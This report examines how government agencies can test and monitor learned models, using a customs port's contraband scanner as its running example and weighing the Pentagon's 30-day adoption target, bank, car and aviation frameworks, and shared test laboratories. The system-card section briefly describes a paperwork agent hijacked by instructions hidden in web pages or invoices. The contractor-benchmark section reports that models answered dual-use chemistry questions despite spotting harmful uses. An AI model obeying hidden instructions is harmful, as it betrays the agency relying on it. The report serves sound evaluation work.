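Critics say assurance cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, has argued that people asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, when they should be looking for ways it is unsafe. A 2006 accident supports her argument. A British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, and that a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway had undermined the work.

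The usual remedy is to assign a reviewer to attack the case. Suppose the port's reviewer asks who packed the 181 staged containers and learns that the same four officers packed all of them, about 45 each. If the correlation between the model's results on one officer's containers is only 0.05, the formula for repeated scans gives

181/(1 + 44.25 × 0.05) = 56

independent cases. That is fewer than the 59 needed for even the smallest test, which allows no misses, and this model missed four. The first claim in the table has lost most of its support, although every number in the evidence column is correct.

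A reviewer who keeps raising objections could block any system. Kapusta and colleagues start from the principle that no system is free of risk, and the port can apply it by requiring reviewers to state what evidence would answer each objection. Here, that evidence would come from a new test with containers packed by many different people. The director might reasonably refuse to wait for evidence about a smuggling method that nobody has used, but the record should then list the objection as an accepted risk.

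### Comparing an update with the old model

A year later the vendor offers a retrained model. The port runs both versions on 1,000 containers with contraband, which include more dense cargo than its normal traffic. The old model finds 950 and the new one 955:

| | New model finds it | New model misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Old model finds it | 925 | 25 |
| Old model misses it | 30 | 20 |

The new model finds 30 containers that the old one missed, and misses 25 that the old one found. The other 945 cannot help to decide which model is better, because both models gave the same answer. McNemar's test therefore uses only the 55 disagreements. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favour one as the other. The test statistic is

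(30 − 25)²/(30 + 25) = 25/55 = 0.45,

and it would have to exceed 3.84 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. By the exact calculation, two equally good models would produce a split at least as uneven as 30 to 25 about 59 per cent of the time. With 55 disagreements, the port would need a split of at least 36 to 19 before it could rule out chance at that level.

The estimated gain is half a percentage point, with a margin of about 1.5 points either way, so the new model could be anywhere from 1 point worse than the old one to 2 points better. If the two models kept disagreeing at the same rates, the port would need about 8,500 containers for a gain this small to be statistically significant.

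Even a statistically significant gain would not be enough to justify accepting the update, because the 25 new misses may be worse than the 30 new finds. Inspectors should look at all 55. Suppose that 10 of the 25 hold firearms, but only 2 of the 30 do. The new model then misses eight more containers with firearms than the old one, although it finds five more containers overall. Two models equally good at finding firearms would produce a split at least this uneven only about 4 per cent of the time. The port had a separate requirement for firearms from the start, so this pattern did not come from searching through dozens of features. The port should reject the update, or run both models and open whatever either of them flags. Running both would catch 980 of the 1,000, but would also raise more false alarms.

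The port can repeat such comparisons only if it has unused test cases. CDAO tells testers to save data for later because their first split between training and test data will almost certainly be wrong. It also warns that their first measures will be wrong.

### Drift, incidents and withdrawal

The model's performance can fall even if nobody updates it. Kapusta and colleagues call for reassessment at regular intervals, after major changes and whenever a possible unforeseen risk appears. For the port, the triggers might include these:

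| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The number of alarms moves well away from 100 a day | Check the scanners, then retest on harmless cargo |
| A new route's share of traffic doubles | Stage containers packed as exporters on that route pack them |
| An engineer changes the program that compresses scans | Rerun the sequestered scans through the live system |
| The model misses five or more of a month's 30 planted containers | Retest fully, with inspectors reading every scan in the meantime |
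| Police find a weapon that came through the port | Retrieve the stored scan and look for similar misses |

Alarm counts reveal a rise in false alarms within days, because false alarms are so common. The counts are almost no help in detecting missed contraband, because the model correctly flags about one container every two days. If the model stopped finding contraband altogether, the daily total would hardly change.

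Planted containers fill this gap. Suppose staff plant 30 each month, and the port retests the model whenever it misses five or more. At a miss rate of 5 per cent, that would happen in only 1.6 per cent of months, so the port would order an unnecessary retest about once in five years. If the detection rate fell to 77.5 per cent, as in the earlier example of a new shipping route, the port would have an 84 per cent chance of detecting the fall in any given month. But this works only if staff plant containers on the new route too, so the port should also monitor where its traffic comes from.

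The port learns of some failures only when staff report them. Section 1501 of the House bill would create an incident programme for the Department of Defense and protect people who report in good faith. The programme would cover near misses as well as actual harm, and a central official would decide whether each report needs a response locally, from one programme or across the department. A badly calibrated scanner at the port is a local matter, but a packing method that defeats the model affects every port using that model.

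For the most serious group, the House Armed Services Committee would require proof that staff have put the fix in place before anyone continues to use the system but, as drafted, not proof that the fix works. Kapusta and colleagues ask for both, and the port should too. If the vendor responds to a missed pistol by adding 500 pistol scans to the training data, the port should test the new version on pistols that do not appear in those scans.

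The port also needs a plan for withdrawing the model, because it may no longer be able to work without one. Reading 5,000 scans a day at a minute each takes 83 hours, or about 12 inspectors on seven-hour shifts, and the port now has five inspectors to handle alarms. It should keep the previous version ready, know where to borrow staff, and let the duty manager switch the model off without first proving that it has failed.

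### Approving updates in advance

A full review of every update would discourage useful ones. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, offers an alternative called a predetermined change control plan. In its application, a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. Other significant changes still need a fresh review. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for these plans in December 2022, and the agency published final guidance for AI devices two years later.

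The port could approve in advance any retraining that keeps the same network design, scanners and display. Its plan for these updates might require that the lower limit for the change in detection rate is no worse than a 1-point loss, that the system misses no more firearms than before, and that alarms stay between 80 and 120 a day. The vendor's update would narrowly meet the overall detection requirement but fail because it misses more firearms. If the plan had included only the overall requirement, the port would have approved the update.

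Small permitted losses can also accumulate. If each of five updates lowers the true detection rate by 0.9 percentage points, and the port compares each only with the version before it, the rate falls from 95 to 90.5 per cent without any single update breaking the limit. The port should therefore also compare every update with the version it first approved. New scanners or refrigerated cargo change the operating conditions, so the plan should not cover them.

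### The Pentagon's 30-day aim

In January 2026 the Department of Defense published an AI strategy that required the department to adopt frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, within 30 days of their release. According to War on the Rocks, the strategy left how to do this to later guidance and set up a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing requirements not set by statute. A presidential memorandum in June repeated the one-month target. It also called for reliable and controllable AI, but named no office to check for this and directed no money to the work.

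In 30 days, the port could run a new model on all its test scans, attack the model, and compare it with the old one. But at one planted container a day, the port could plant only 30, about half the number in the smallest useful test. Its trial with inspectors takes just over six months.

There is a good argument for not waiting. If the model raises the share of contraband that inspectors stop from 75 to 90 per cent, about 2.3 more containers get through for each month of delay. The version being tested may also be replaced before a six-month trial ends. The department's existing procedures are slower still. According to War on the Rocks, a single security authorisation takes 12 to 18 months, a pace designed for systems that seldom change.

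The argument for delaying release is that the model may do harm, and that nobody will know without a test. In the earlier example where inspectors lost faith in the flags, the port stopped 71 per cent of contraband instead of 75, so it missed about 0.57 more containers a month. On these figures alone, the port should release the model at once if it thinks the chance of a good result is above 0.57/(0.57 + 2.28), or 20 per cent. If the harm from a bad model were ten times as large, the chance would have to be above 71 per cent.

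In war the harm can be far larger. War on the Rocks reports that US Central Command used Claude, through the Maven targeting system, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of one campaign. If 1 per cent of such recommendations were wrong and nobody caught the errors, there would be about ten wrong targets in a day. The latest public accuracy figures for Maven date from 2024, when it identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time and human analysts did so 84 per cent of the time. These figures are too old to describe the present system, and the lack of newer ones is a reason for caution. The article also argues that haste can be self-defeating, because operators bypass systems they do not trust.

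Thirty days is therefore a reasonable target when a person still checks everything and the organisation can easily go back to the previous version. It is too short when one error can kill, unless the evidence from an earlier version clearly carries over. As a compromise, temporary approval could let the port use a new model after 30 days to set the reading order, with inspectors still reading every scan, while the six-month trial runs on selected shifts. This takes testers, and the Pentagon now has fewer of them. In May 2025 it cut the staff of DOT&E, its operational test office, roughly in half, and the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list.

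### The provision in the fiscal 2027 bill

Section 1512 of the House bill would write the target into law as the Artificial Intelligence Model Rapid Deployment Framework. The framework would aim to enable deployment within 30 days after a model becomes publicly available. It would apply to central platforms that serve many parts of the department, but not to a platform built for a single weapon or mission. An evaluator with access before public release would have more than 30 days.

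The section requires security testing, a registry that tracks each model's versions and performance, and compliance with all applicable testing rules. The compliance requirement may be weaker than it looks, because a rule that the Barrier Removal Board has waived presumably no longer applies. The department would also have to measure how long it takes to evaluate, authorise, deploy and update models, and report to Congress each year on progress towards the 30-day target. The section does not require a similar report on how many models failed after deployment.

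Congress had apparently not settled the bill by early December 2026. The full House committee kept section 1512 in the version it approved, according to JED's *House Armed Services Committee Approves FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The House then passed its bill by 216 votes to 212, Williams reported in July in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (2026). In the Senate, a vote to move towards debate on a separate bill failed on 14 July despite a 50 to 46 majority, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). MeriTalk reports that the Senate bill calls for a department-wide system for deploying AI agents.

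Negotiators were still working on a joint text in November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. The midterm elections had made the outcome harder to predict because Democrats were about to take control of both chambers. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future "uncertain and politically complicated". If section 1512 does not become law, the department can still pursue its own 30-day target, but without the registry and yearly reports the section would require.

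## Adapting private-sector testing frameworks to government

Many software firms release new versions every few days, far faster than the Pentagon's 30-day target for adopting new models. Banks, carmakers and aircraft manufacturers move more slowly, but like government they have to test models whose errors can do serious harm. A government agency can borrow methods from all of these industries, but each method depends on conditions the agency may lack, such as quick feedback about errors or customers who can sue.

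### Tests at every build, and release in stages

When a programmer at a large software firm submits a change, a server assembles the new version (a step called a build), runs thousands of automatic tests on it, and rejects the change if any test fails. With a learned model, new training data or a new training run also triggers the tests. Scores vary a little between training runs, so the firm accepts scores within set limits instead of requiring identical outputs. If the port's vendor changed the program that compresses scans, the server could run 2,000 stored scans through the new version and block the change because 31 flags were different.

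Adapting private-sector testing frameworks can save government a great deal of time. *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter of the National Academies' Air Force study, reports that one developer built automated tests for Project Maven, the Pentagon's image-analysis programme, and cut the time needed to evaluate a vendor's model from months to hours. The tests used data that the vendors had not seen, but they measured only the accuracy of models in isolation. The committee found that such tools did not yet extend to whole systems.

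Firms usually release a version that passes its automatic tests to a small share of users first. Suppose a video service has 10 million users a day, and playback fails for 2 per cent of them. The firm gives the new version to 1 per cent of users, or 100,000 people. If it works as well as the old one, the firm expects about 2,000 failures on the first day, with a standard deviation of 44. If the new version raises the failure rate to 2.2 per cent, the firm will see about 2,200 failures, which is too many to attribute to chance. The firm can then restore the old version after about 200 additional people have lost a few minutes.

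One per cent of the port's traffic is 50 containers a day. At the base rate, one of those containers holds contraband about every 200 days, and if the model misses it, probably nobody will find out.

### Safety cases and crash rates for driverless cars

Underwriters Laboratories, a US safety organisation, published UL 4600 in 2020 as a standard for driverless cars and other autonomous products. The manufacturer writes a safety case, a kind of assurance case, which must address the hazards and topics listed in the standard. An independent assessor then checks it. The standard sets no pass mark and prescribes no particular road test.

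The manufacturer also chooses safety performance indicators, which are measurements that would show a claim in the case to be false. If the case claims that the car keeps at least a metre away from cyclists, the manufacturer counts how often it comes closer. Too many such events undermine the claim even if nobody is hurt. The port claims that scans outside the operating conditions always reach an inspector. It could count the containers that left after a scan from an uncalibrated machine that no inspector saw, and a single one would disprove the claim.

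*Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) lists UL 4600 among several promising standards that each cover one industry, and notes the lack of guidelines that apply across industries. Because UL 4600 consists largely of topics for a safety argument to cover, an agency could adapt its structure more easily than it could adapt a list of road tests.

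Once cars are in service, a company can compare their crashes per mile with those of human drivers on similar roads. The result depends on the human benchmark, but a large difference can remain even if the benchmark is inaccurate. Waymo reported 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than its benchmark, a reduction of 841, which implies about 185 crashes where the benchmark predicted 1,026. If the benchmark were 25 per cent too high, the reduction would still be 77 per cent. This kind of comparison works because cars drive many millions of miles, crashes are hard to hide, and other road users don't study the software for ways to make it fail.

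The manufacturer also has reason to be careful because an injured person's lawyer may present a false claim in its safety case to a jury. The threat of a lawsuit is weaker in government. US law generally bars negligence claims against the federal government over goods that customs officers detain. A military contractor can often avoid liability for a design fault if it followed the government's precise specifications and disclosed the dangers it knew about. An agency that borrows UL 4600 therefore needs another penalty for false claims, such as a contract that lets it recover the purchase price.

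### Independent validation in banks

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan and how much money to hold against losses. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US regulators, replaced guidance that had applied since 2011. It divides validation into three parts:

- **Conceptual soundness.** Reviewers examine the model's design, assumptions and data, and the developers' own tests.
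- **Outcomes analysis.** They compare the model's predictions with what happened.
- **Ongoing monitoring.** They check whether changes in customers, products or markets have made the model less accurate.

The regulators call the reviewers' critical work "effective challenge". It requires people with enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get the faults fixed. Government testers may well have the expertise and independence but lack the standing. If the port's testers can only send a report to the manager who bought the model, then however good the report is, they do not provide effective challenge.

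Banks also keep an inventory of their models, which helps them find weaknesses that several models share. With an inventory, the port might discover that its scanning model and the model that ranks exporters were trained on the same inspection records. Mistakes in those records would affect both models, so agreement between them would be weak evidence that a container is safe.

Outcomes analysis is harder to transfer. If a bank's model predicts that 2 per cent of 10,000 borrowers will default within a year, the bank expects 200 defaults, with a standard deviation of 14. If 260 borrowers default, the bank knows something is wrong. The port rarely learns what was in the containers it releases, so it can compare the model's flags only with what it finds in containers it planted or opened at random.

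The 2026 guidance is also looser than a government buyer might expect. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. A bank with an urgent need may use a model before validation is complete, with tighter limits or closer monitoring. The guidance does not cover generative models or agents. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the three regulators, says the regulators plan to ask for information on how banks use such systems. The port can therefore use the guidance as a pattern for its scanning model, but not for the agent that reads shipping papers.

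### The draft aviation standard

Engineers who certify conventional aircraft software trace each requirement to the lines of code that fulfil it. A learned model has no such lines, because its behaviour comes from training. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, has worked on this problem since 2019. Its draft standard, called ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE, sets out a process for developing learned components and getting them approved. As in AMLAS, engineers state requirements for the data and the model, and record how they checked them.

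EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited public comments on the draft standard from 1 August to mid-September 2025. That August, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) told a meeting of the US aviation regulator that they aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. A buyer who wants to cite it in a contract should check that a final version exists. Much of the supporting material was due later. EUROCAE's schedule gave June 2027 for both its explanatory document and a study of gaps concerning reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. EASA, the European regulator, has held a consultation on a third issue of its own AI guidance, which also covers reinforcement learning.

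Aircraft makers can use a slow process because a certified component may stay the same for years. They also treat accidents and attacks largely separately, and EUROCAE planned a separate report on information security for AI systems. Smugglers are the main hazard at the port, so its testers cannot treat attacks separately.

### System cards

When a developer releases a general-purpose model, it often publishes a system card, a document that describes the tests it ran, the results, known faults and the safeguards it added. The developer can run tests that outsiders cannot, for example on versions without safety filters. But it also has a product to sell, and it chooses which tests to run and which results to publish.

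A card is most useful to a buyer as a list of faults to look for. Suppose the card for the port's paperwork agent reports that instructions hidden in web pages hijacked the model in 2 per cent of attempts. The port learns that hijacking is possible and that the developer tested for it. Instructions hidden in a scanned invoice could succeed much more or less often, so the port should test those itself.

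### What an agency would have to change

| Element | Assumption | Does it hold in government? | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release in stages | Feedback is plentiful and early errors are tolerable | Often for office software, but not for the port's scans | Plant cases with known answers and keep the old model's flags during the trial |
| Tests at every build | The tester can share data with the developer | Not if the data are secret or personal | The developer runs open tests, and the agency runs secret ones on its own computers |
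| UL 4600 safety case | Liability in court discourages false claims | Only weakly, because the law protects many agencies and contractors | Contract penalties and a reviewer who can stop the release |
| Crash-rate comparison | No determined enemy studies the system | For accidents, yes; for smuggling, fraud and war, no | Use testers who change their methods, and repeat the comparison |
| Bank validation | Developer and tester work in one firm, and outcomes become known | Often neither is true | Secure access to the model by contract and sample the unflagged cases |
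| Draft aviation standard | Products change slowly, and others deal with attacks | Less often for models that vendors retrain | Add attacks to the tests and plan for updates |
| System card | The developer's own tests are fair and fit the buyer's use | The buyer cannot tell from the card alone | Repeat the important tests and add the agency's own tasks |

### Staged release at the port

The first row shows how much an agency may have to change. The port's old model detects 95 per cent of contraband. Suppose the vendor's new version has passed the tests on staged containers but, because of a fault those tests missed, detects only 60 per cent in live traffic. About 15 containers with contraband arrive each month. If the port switched over completely, the new version would miss

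15 × (0.95 − 0.60) = 5.25

more of them each month than the old one. If the port used the new version for only 10 per cent of containers, the expected number of extra misses would be about 0.5.

That protection disappears if smugglers can choose which version checks their goods. Suppose the port installs the new version in one lane out of ten, and smugglers find out that the lane is easier to get through. If they send all 15 containers there, the port expects 5.25 extra misses, as many as if it had installed the new version in every lane. The port's computer should therefore pick the version at random after each container has been scanned, using the new one 10 per cent of the time.

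The port can also prevent the extra misses by having inspectors check every container in the trial group that either version flags. The new version can then add detections but not remove any. If it raises false alarms on 1 per cent of the harmless containers that the old version passes, a trial group of 500 containers a day gives inspectors about 5 more alarms a day. Running both versions on all the port's traffic would give them 50 more, on top of the usual 100. Starting small at the port therefore mostly limits the inspectors' work, while continuing to check the old version's flags prevents the extra misses.

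The feedback comes from the 30 planted containers that staff already use each month. The computer can run the new version on all 30 scans, including those outside the trial group. If the port stops the trial when the new version misses five or more, a version that detects 60 per cent has a 99.8 per cent chance of being stopped within a month. But a version that detects 90 per cent has only an 18 per cent chance of being stopped, although it misses twice as much contraband as the requirement allows. Even after two months, a version that missed three of 60 could still have a true miss rate of 12 per cent.

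The video service found a tiny fault in a day, but the port needs a month to find a gross fault and may miss a moderate one, so it has to do most of its testing before release. It should keep using the old version's flags until the new version has passed on a large set of staged containers, such as the 181 it used for the first approval.

### When the developer and the tester are separate

In a private firm, the people who train a model and those who test it can usually see the same data. Seif and colleagues, whose group included a DOT&E official, argue that many methods from machine-learning research are inadequate for defence purchases because different organisations develop and test the systems. The contractor may not hand over its training data, and the government may be unable to share sensitive mission data that would improve the model. Contractor, developmental and operational tests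 also differ in their aims and realism, so their results are hard to combine.

The port has a smaller version of this problem. It will not give the vendor its file of recent weapon seizures, and the vendor will not give the port its training scans. Suppose the scans of 30 of the port's 181 test containers were already in the vendor's training data, because both sides had obtained them from the scanner's manufacturer. The model flagged 177 of the 181 containers, including all 30. Without those 30, it flagged 147 of 151, which is still 97 per cent. But a test that allows four misses needs 181 cases that were not in the training data, so the model no longer passes.

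The two sides can find such duplicates without revealing their files. Each can run the same program to turn every scan into a short code, called a digital fingerprint, and a third party can compare the two lists. This finds exact copies but misses cropped or recompressed scans. To find those, the port needs a contract that lets its testers or a trusted laboratory search the training data at the vendor's premises.

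Seif and colleagues recommend building up evidence throughout development, from cheap simulations to realistic trials, so that each test can draw on the earlier ones. The port would therefore need the vendor's early results in enough detail to reuse them. A summary such as "96 per cent on internal tests" is of little use. With a list of every test scan, including the type of cargo, the scanner and the result, the port's testers could work out which conditions to concentrate on.

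Separation also has an advantage, because a tester employed by the port does not depend on the vendor for a salary and may have less reason than the developer's own testers to want the product to ship. An agency should therefore try to remove the barriers to information while keeping the testers independent.

### What the National Academies thought would transfer

The National Academies committee compared the Air Force with companies that could already deploy AI reliably. Those companies had invested heavily in organised data, wrote requirements with testing in mind, and treated model production as a manufacturing process with its own quality checks. The Air Force had made its data easier to find but lacked rigorous tools for building and tracking data sets, and its simulations were ad hoc. The committee wanted the Air Force to adopt the continuous cycle of testing, monitoring and retraining,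 and thought it could catch up fairly quickly if leaders provided the money and staff.

The committee did not think the Air Force could simply buy commercial tools. Many rely on a constant, fast connection to a commercial cloud, which a unit near the front may not have. Such a unit might have to retrain and retest models on its own computers, and the committee knew of no ready-made product for this. Operational units also had no staff trained to monitor or recertify a model after the testers handed it over.

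Driverless-car development was the committee's main case study. Some companies save data selectively when the software and the human driver disagree, which leaves them less to review and makes more of it useful. The port could save the scans on which its model and its inspectors disagree, but it would learn less than a car company does. A safety driver watches the whole journey, whereas the port's inspectors look only at the 100 or so flagged containers a day, so their disagreements with the model reveal false alarms but almost nothing about misses.

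The committee also described how NVIDIA, which makes chips and software for such cars, limits the damage from a faulty network. NVIDIA pairs the network with conventional rules, and a third program, an arbiter, chooses the safer result. If the network and the rules each fail in 1 per cent of cases and their failures are independent, both fail together in 0.01 per cent. Two neural networks are less likely to fail independently, because the same odd image may mislead both. If two networks with that 1 per cent failure rate shared half their failures, both would fail together in 0.5 per cent of cases, 50 times as often. The port would therefore gain more by adding a radiation detector or a rule about dense cargo than by buying a second model trained on similar scans.

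Much of this account came from a presentation by NVIDIA, which sells the infrastructure it described, and the committee did not present its comparison as comprehensive. The account is good evidence of how one sophisticated company works, but it does not show that the method produces safer cars than the alternatives.

The committee agreed with DOT&E that if a system's failure could endanger a mission or people's safety, every substantive update needs an operational test before it enters service. It suggested that a realistic simulation could keep this test short, and expected later versions to need less testing than early ones. This is slower than at a software firm, where an update may reach some users within minutes of passing automatic tests.

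### Four practices that Pentagon policy largely lacks

In GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), auditors who work for Congress compared the Department of Defense's test policies with four practices they had found at leading companies:

- Testers take part in early decisions, including the acquisition strategy, which is the plan for developing and buying the system.
- Testing proceeds in repeated rounds while the design is still changing, and aims first at a basic version that is useful enough to field.
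- Testers use digital twins, which are virtual copies that update with data from the real product, and digital threads, which are shared records that connect everyone working on it.
- Users give feedback throughout.

The department's policies included parts of these practices for software and urgent purchases, but largely left them out for the two routes that account for most spending on weapons. The larger route covers 79 major programmes, on which the department planned to spend about $2.3 trillion. Those programmes were expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, up from 10 years for a similar group in 2019.

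GAO also examined eight programmes: the T-7A trainer, the F-22 and F-35 fighters, the Army's augmented-reality headset, its XM30 combat vehicle and its new assault aircraft, the Ford class aircraft carrier, and a Navy landing craft. None of their acquisition strategies and test plans covered using digital twins and threads in testing to support repeated rounds of development. The T-7A's strategy did not describe timely access to the contractor's test data and digital model. The F-22's plans for new sensors did not describe how continuing feedback from users could be used in testing. The assault aircraft's managers intended to use digital tools, but not for repeated rounds of testing. Officials for nearly half the programmes said they had not asked testers for advice on the acquisition strategy.

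GAO acknowledges that eight programmes cannot represent the whole department. But it chose them partly because officials or documents had suggested that they might use modern tools or test methods, so the absence of these practices is stronger evidence that the department lacks them than it would be in a random sample. The review is weaker evidence that the practices would speed up weapons programmes. GAO drew the practices from companies that were already successful, and it did not estimate the costs and savings of its recommendations when the department asked for them. The review also did not focus on learned models.

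GAO made 13 recommendations. Twelve of them asked four groups of officials to put three changes into test policy, and the last concerned acquisition policy:

| Who should act | Testers advise on acquisition strategy | Repeated testing with digital twins | Agreements for user feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering office, with DOT&E | Partly agreed | Partly agreed | Partly agreed |
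| Air Force | Agreed | Agreed | Agreed |
| Army | Agreed | Agreed | Agreed |
| Navy | Partly agreed | Partly agreed | Rejected |
| Acquisition office | Agreed | | |

The department agreed with seven of GAO's recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one, but agreement may not bring much change. The Air Force accepted all three recommendations addressed to it but said its existing policy was enough for two of them. The department said it could not use test policy to require testers' advice until the acquisition office had changed its own rules. The Navy preferred to wait for department-wide changes before revising its own policy. The Navy rejected one recommendation because its programmes already consult fleet operators about test conditions, which GAO did not consider equivalent to a continuing agreement with users. A separate order from the secretary in November 2025 called for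 better test infrastructure but less oversight of testing, and came too late for GAO to assess.

Involving testers early helps most with getting access to data. Air Force officials told GAO that negotiations for a contractor's models and data had sometimes taken an extra year. If a similar dispute delayed a port model that raised the share of contraband stopped from 75 to 90 per cent, about 27 more contraband containers would get through. A tester who reads the draft contract can ask for the data while vendors are still competing, when the port has the most bargaining power.

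### When a contractor writes the government's tests

An agency that lacks expertise can pay a firm to build its tests. In October 2026, Scale AI released DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it built with CAISSI under a February 2025 research agreement. FedScoop reports that experts assembled 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. The questions are realistic and could serve a harmful or harmless purpose, whereas earlier benchmarks concentrated on openly harmful requests.

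Scale ran about 30 leading models on the questions. It reports that they were generally about 50 per cent accurate, with the best reaching about 67 per cent. The models' assessments of a question's danger often differed from the experts', and the models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

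All of these figures come from Scale. With 600 questions, a score of 67 per cent has a margin of about 4 points either way, so the benchmark cannot reliably rank models that score within a few points of each other. High accuracy also does not necessarily mean that a model is dangerous. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that such tests should measure the risk a model adds beyond the tools a person already has, as an uplift study does.

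Such a benchmark may also become outdated quickly. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks in comparable biology benchmarks no longer helped distinguish between models. The government will therefore need new questions regularly, and the firm that wrote the original set will be well placed to sell them.

This arrangement creates a conflict of interest. Scale builds testing infrastructure for both government and private customers, and Meta, which develops its own models, bought a large stake in the company in 2025. A firm in that position could favour subjects in which its customers' models do well, or let the people who train those models see the questions. It could also exaggerate a danger to create demand for more tests. Nothing in the public account of DualChem suggests that Scale did any of this, but an outsider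 could not easily detect such conduct because the questions are secret.

The partners already have some safeguards. According to FedScoop, the government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale's head of policy said the government must analyse the results and make the policy decisions. Scale also keeps the questions private so that models cannot learn them, which protects the test from most developers but not from Scale. Because a research agreement is not a purchase, procurement rules on conflicts of interest may not apply automatically, so the agency should write its own terms. It could pay a fee that does not depend on the results, require the firm to name its owners and any customers that develop models, and bar it from grading its own or its owners' products.

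The agency should also keep some questions that the contractor has never seen. Suppose government chemists write 150 questions, and a model scores 67 per cent on the contractor's 600 but 55 per cent on the government's. The 12-point gap is larger than its margin of error, which is about 9 points. With only 50 government questions, the margin would be about 14 points, and the gap could be due to chance. The government's questions may also be harder, so the agency should compare the other models' scores on both sets. If their scores also fall by 12 points, difficulty is the likely reason. If they fall by only 2, the agency should find out whether the first model's developer had seen the contractor's questions.

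## Dividing the work among organisations and making their results comparable

Twenty ports that buy scanning models from the same three vendors could each stage 181 containers, or 3,620 in all, and still be unable to compare their results. A shared evaluation body could save them much of this work, but the ports would have to decide which tasks to hand over.

### Four forms of body

| Form | What it would do for the ports | An example |
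|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Run all three vendors' models on its own secret scans | NIST's face-recognition evaluations |
| Coordinator | Set common methods, which each port then applies | CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office |
| Accreditor | Inspect outside laboratories and approve the competent ones | NVLAP, NIST's accreditation programme for laboratories |
| Clearinghouse | Collect results and failures from every port and pass them on | The incident programme in the House defence bill |

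One organisation can combine several forms. CAISI tests models itself and also helps other agencies test them. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* describes a March 2026 partnership in which CAISI supplies tools and guidance to the General Services Administration, which runs a platform where federal agencies can try out models. The partners also plan checklists for other agencies to adopt. The body that WestExec proposed in 2020 would mainly have coordinated others' work, as CDAO does for what the Department of Defense calls Responsible AI. According to GAO's October 2026 report *Artificial Intelligence*, CDAO issues the guidance, and the military services and defence agencies carry it out.

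A clearinghouse can find faults that no single port would notice, even if it has no test range. A port that plants 30 test containers a month has only an 18 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the detection rate from the required 95 per cent to 90 per cent. Twenty ports using the same model plant 600 containers a month, and would expect 30 misses at the 95 per cent rate and 60 at the 90 per cent rate. If they retest whenever the monthly total reaches 42 misses, they will retest needlessly in about 2 per cent of months and catch the fall more than 99 per cent of the time. Pooling results in this way works only if the ports run the same version of the model and count misses in the same way.

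### For and against a central laboratory

Few people know how to test learned models, and a central laboratory can make their skills available to all twenty ports. It can also build one library of, say, 1,000 scans and run all three vendors' models on it, so the scores are comparable. The laboratory's staff did not choose the model and have less to lose if it fails.

CDAO reported in 2024 that the defence programmes in a survey were paying for their own test resources but consistently wanted department-wide support. More recently, six of the ten defence organisations surveyed by GAO said that sharing resources and good practice would help them apply the department's principles, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The council where they might have shared these did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

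The first objection to a central laboratory is delay. GAO reports that the department, which now calls itself the War Department, had 378 uses of AI in February 2026. If the laboratory had ten teams, and each could assess eight uses a year, it would need almost five years to assess every use once, without looking at any updates. According to the department, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said in January 2026 that barriers in testing were "now treated as operational risks", so a laboratory with a five-year queue would be an obvious target.

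Central testers may also know too little about the work. NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan for a standard on AI testing, describes a supply chain in which the developer understands the model but not how customers will use it, and the user understands the job but not the model. A central laboratory could know less about the model than the developer does and less about the job than the user does. For example, its staff might be good at packing test containers but not know how smugglers on one coast use refrigerated fish.

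A central laboratory's mistake can also affect every organisation that relies on it. Suppose a vendor offers all twenty ports a bad model. If each port designs its own test, and each test has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly passing the model, two ports on average will install it. If a central laboratory's better test has only a 3 per cent chance of passing it, the average falls to 0.6 ports, but there is a 3 per cent chance that all twenty will install it. With separate tests, the chance that ten or more ports will install it is about 1 in 140,000, provided that their mistakes are independent.

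For hospitals, which patients do not search for weaknesses, that simultaneous failure is a serious argument against a single test. For ports it is weaker than it looks. Smugglers need only one port with a bad model if they can find out which it is, and with separate tests the chance that at least one port has it is

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88 per cent.

On these figures the ports are much safer with one good test than with twenty mediocre ones.

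### Combining central and local tests

The ports could have the central laboratory test whatever they all share and test the rest themselves. The laboratory would run each model on its 1,000 scans. Each of the 20 ports would then stage 59 containers with its own typical cargo, packed by officers who know the local methods. This takes 1,000 + 20 × 59 = 2,180 containers instead of 3,620, and the tests again draw on local knowledge.

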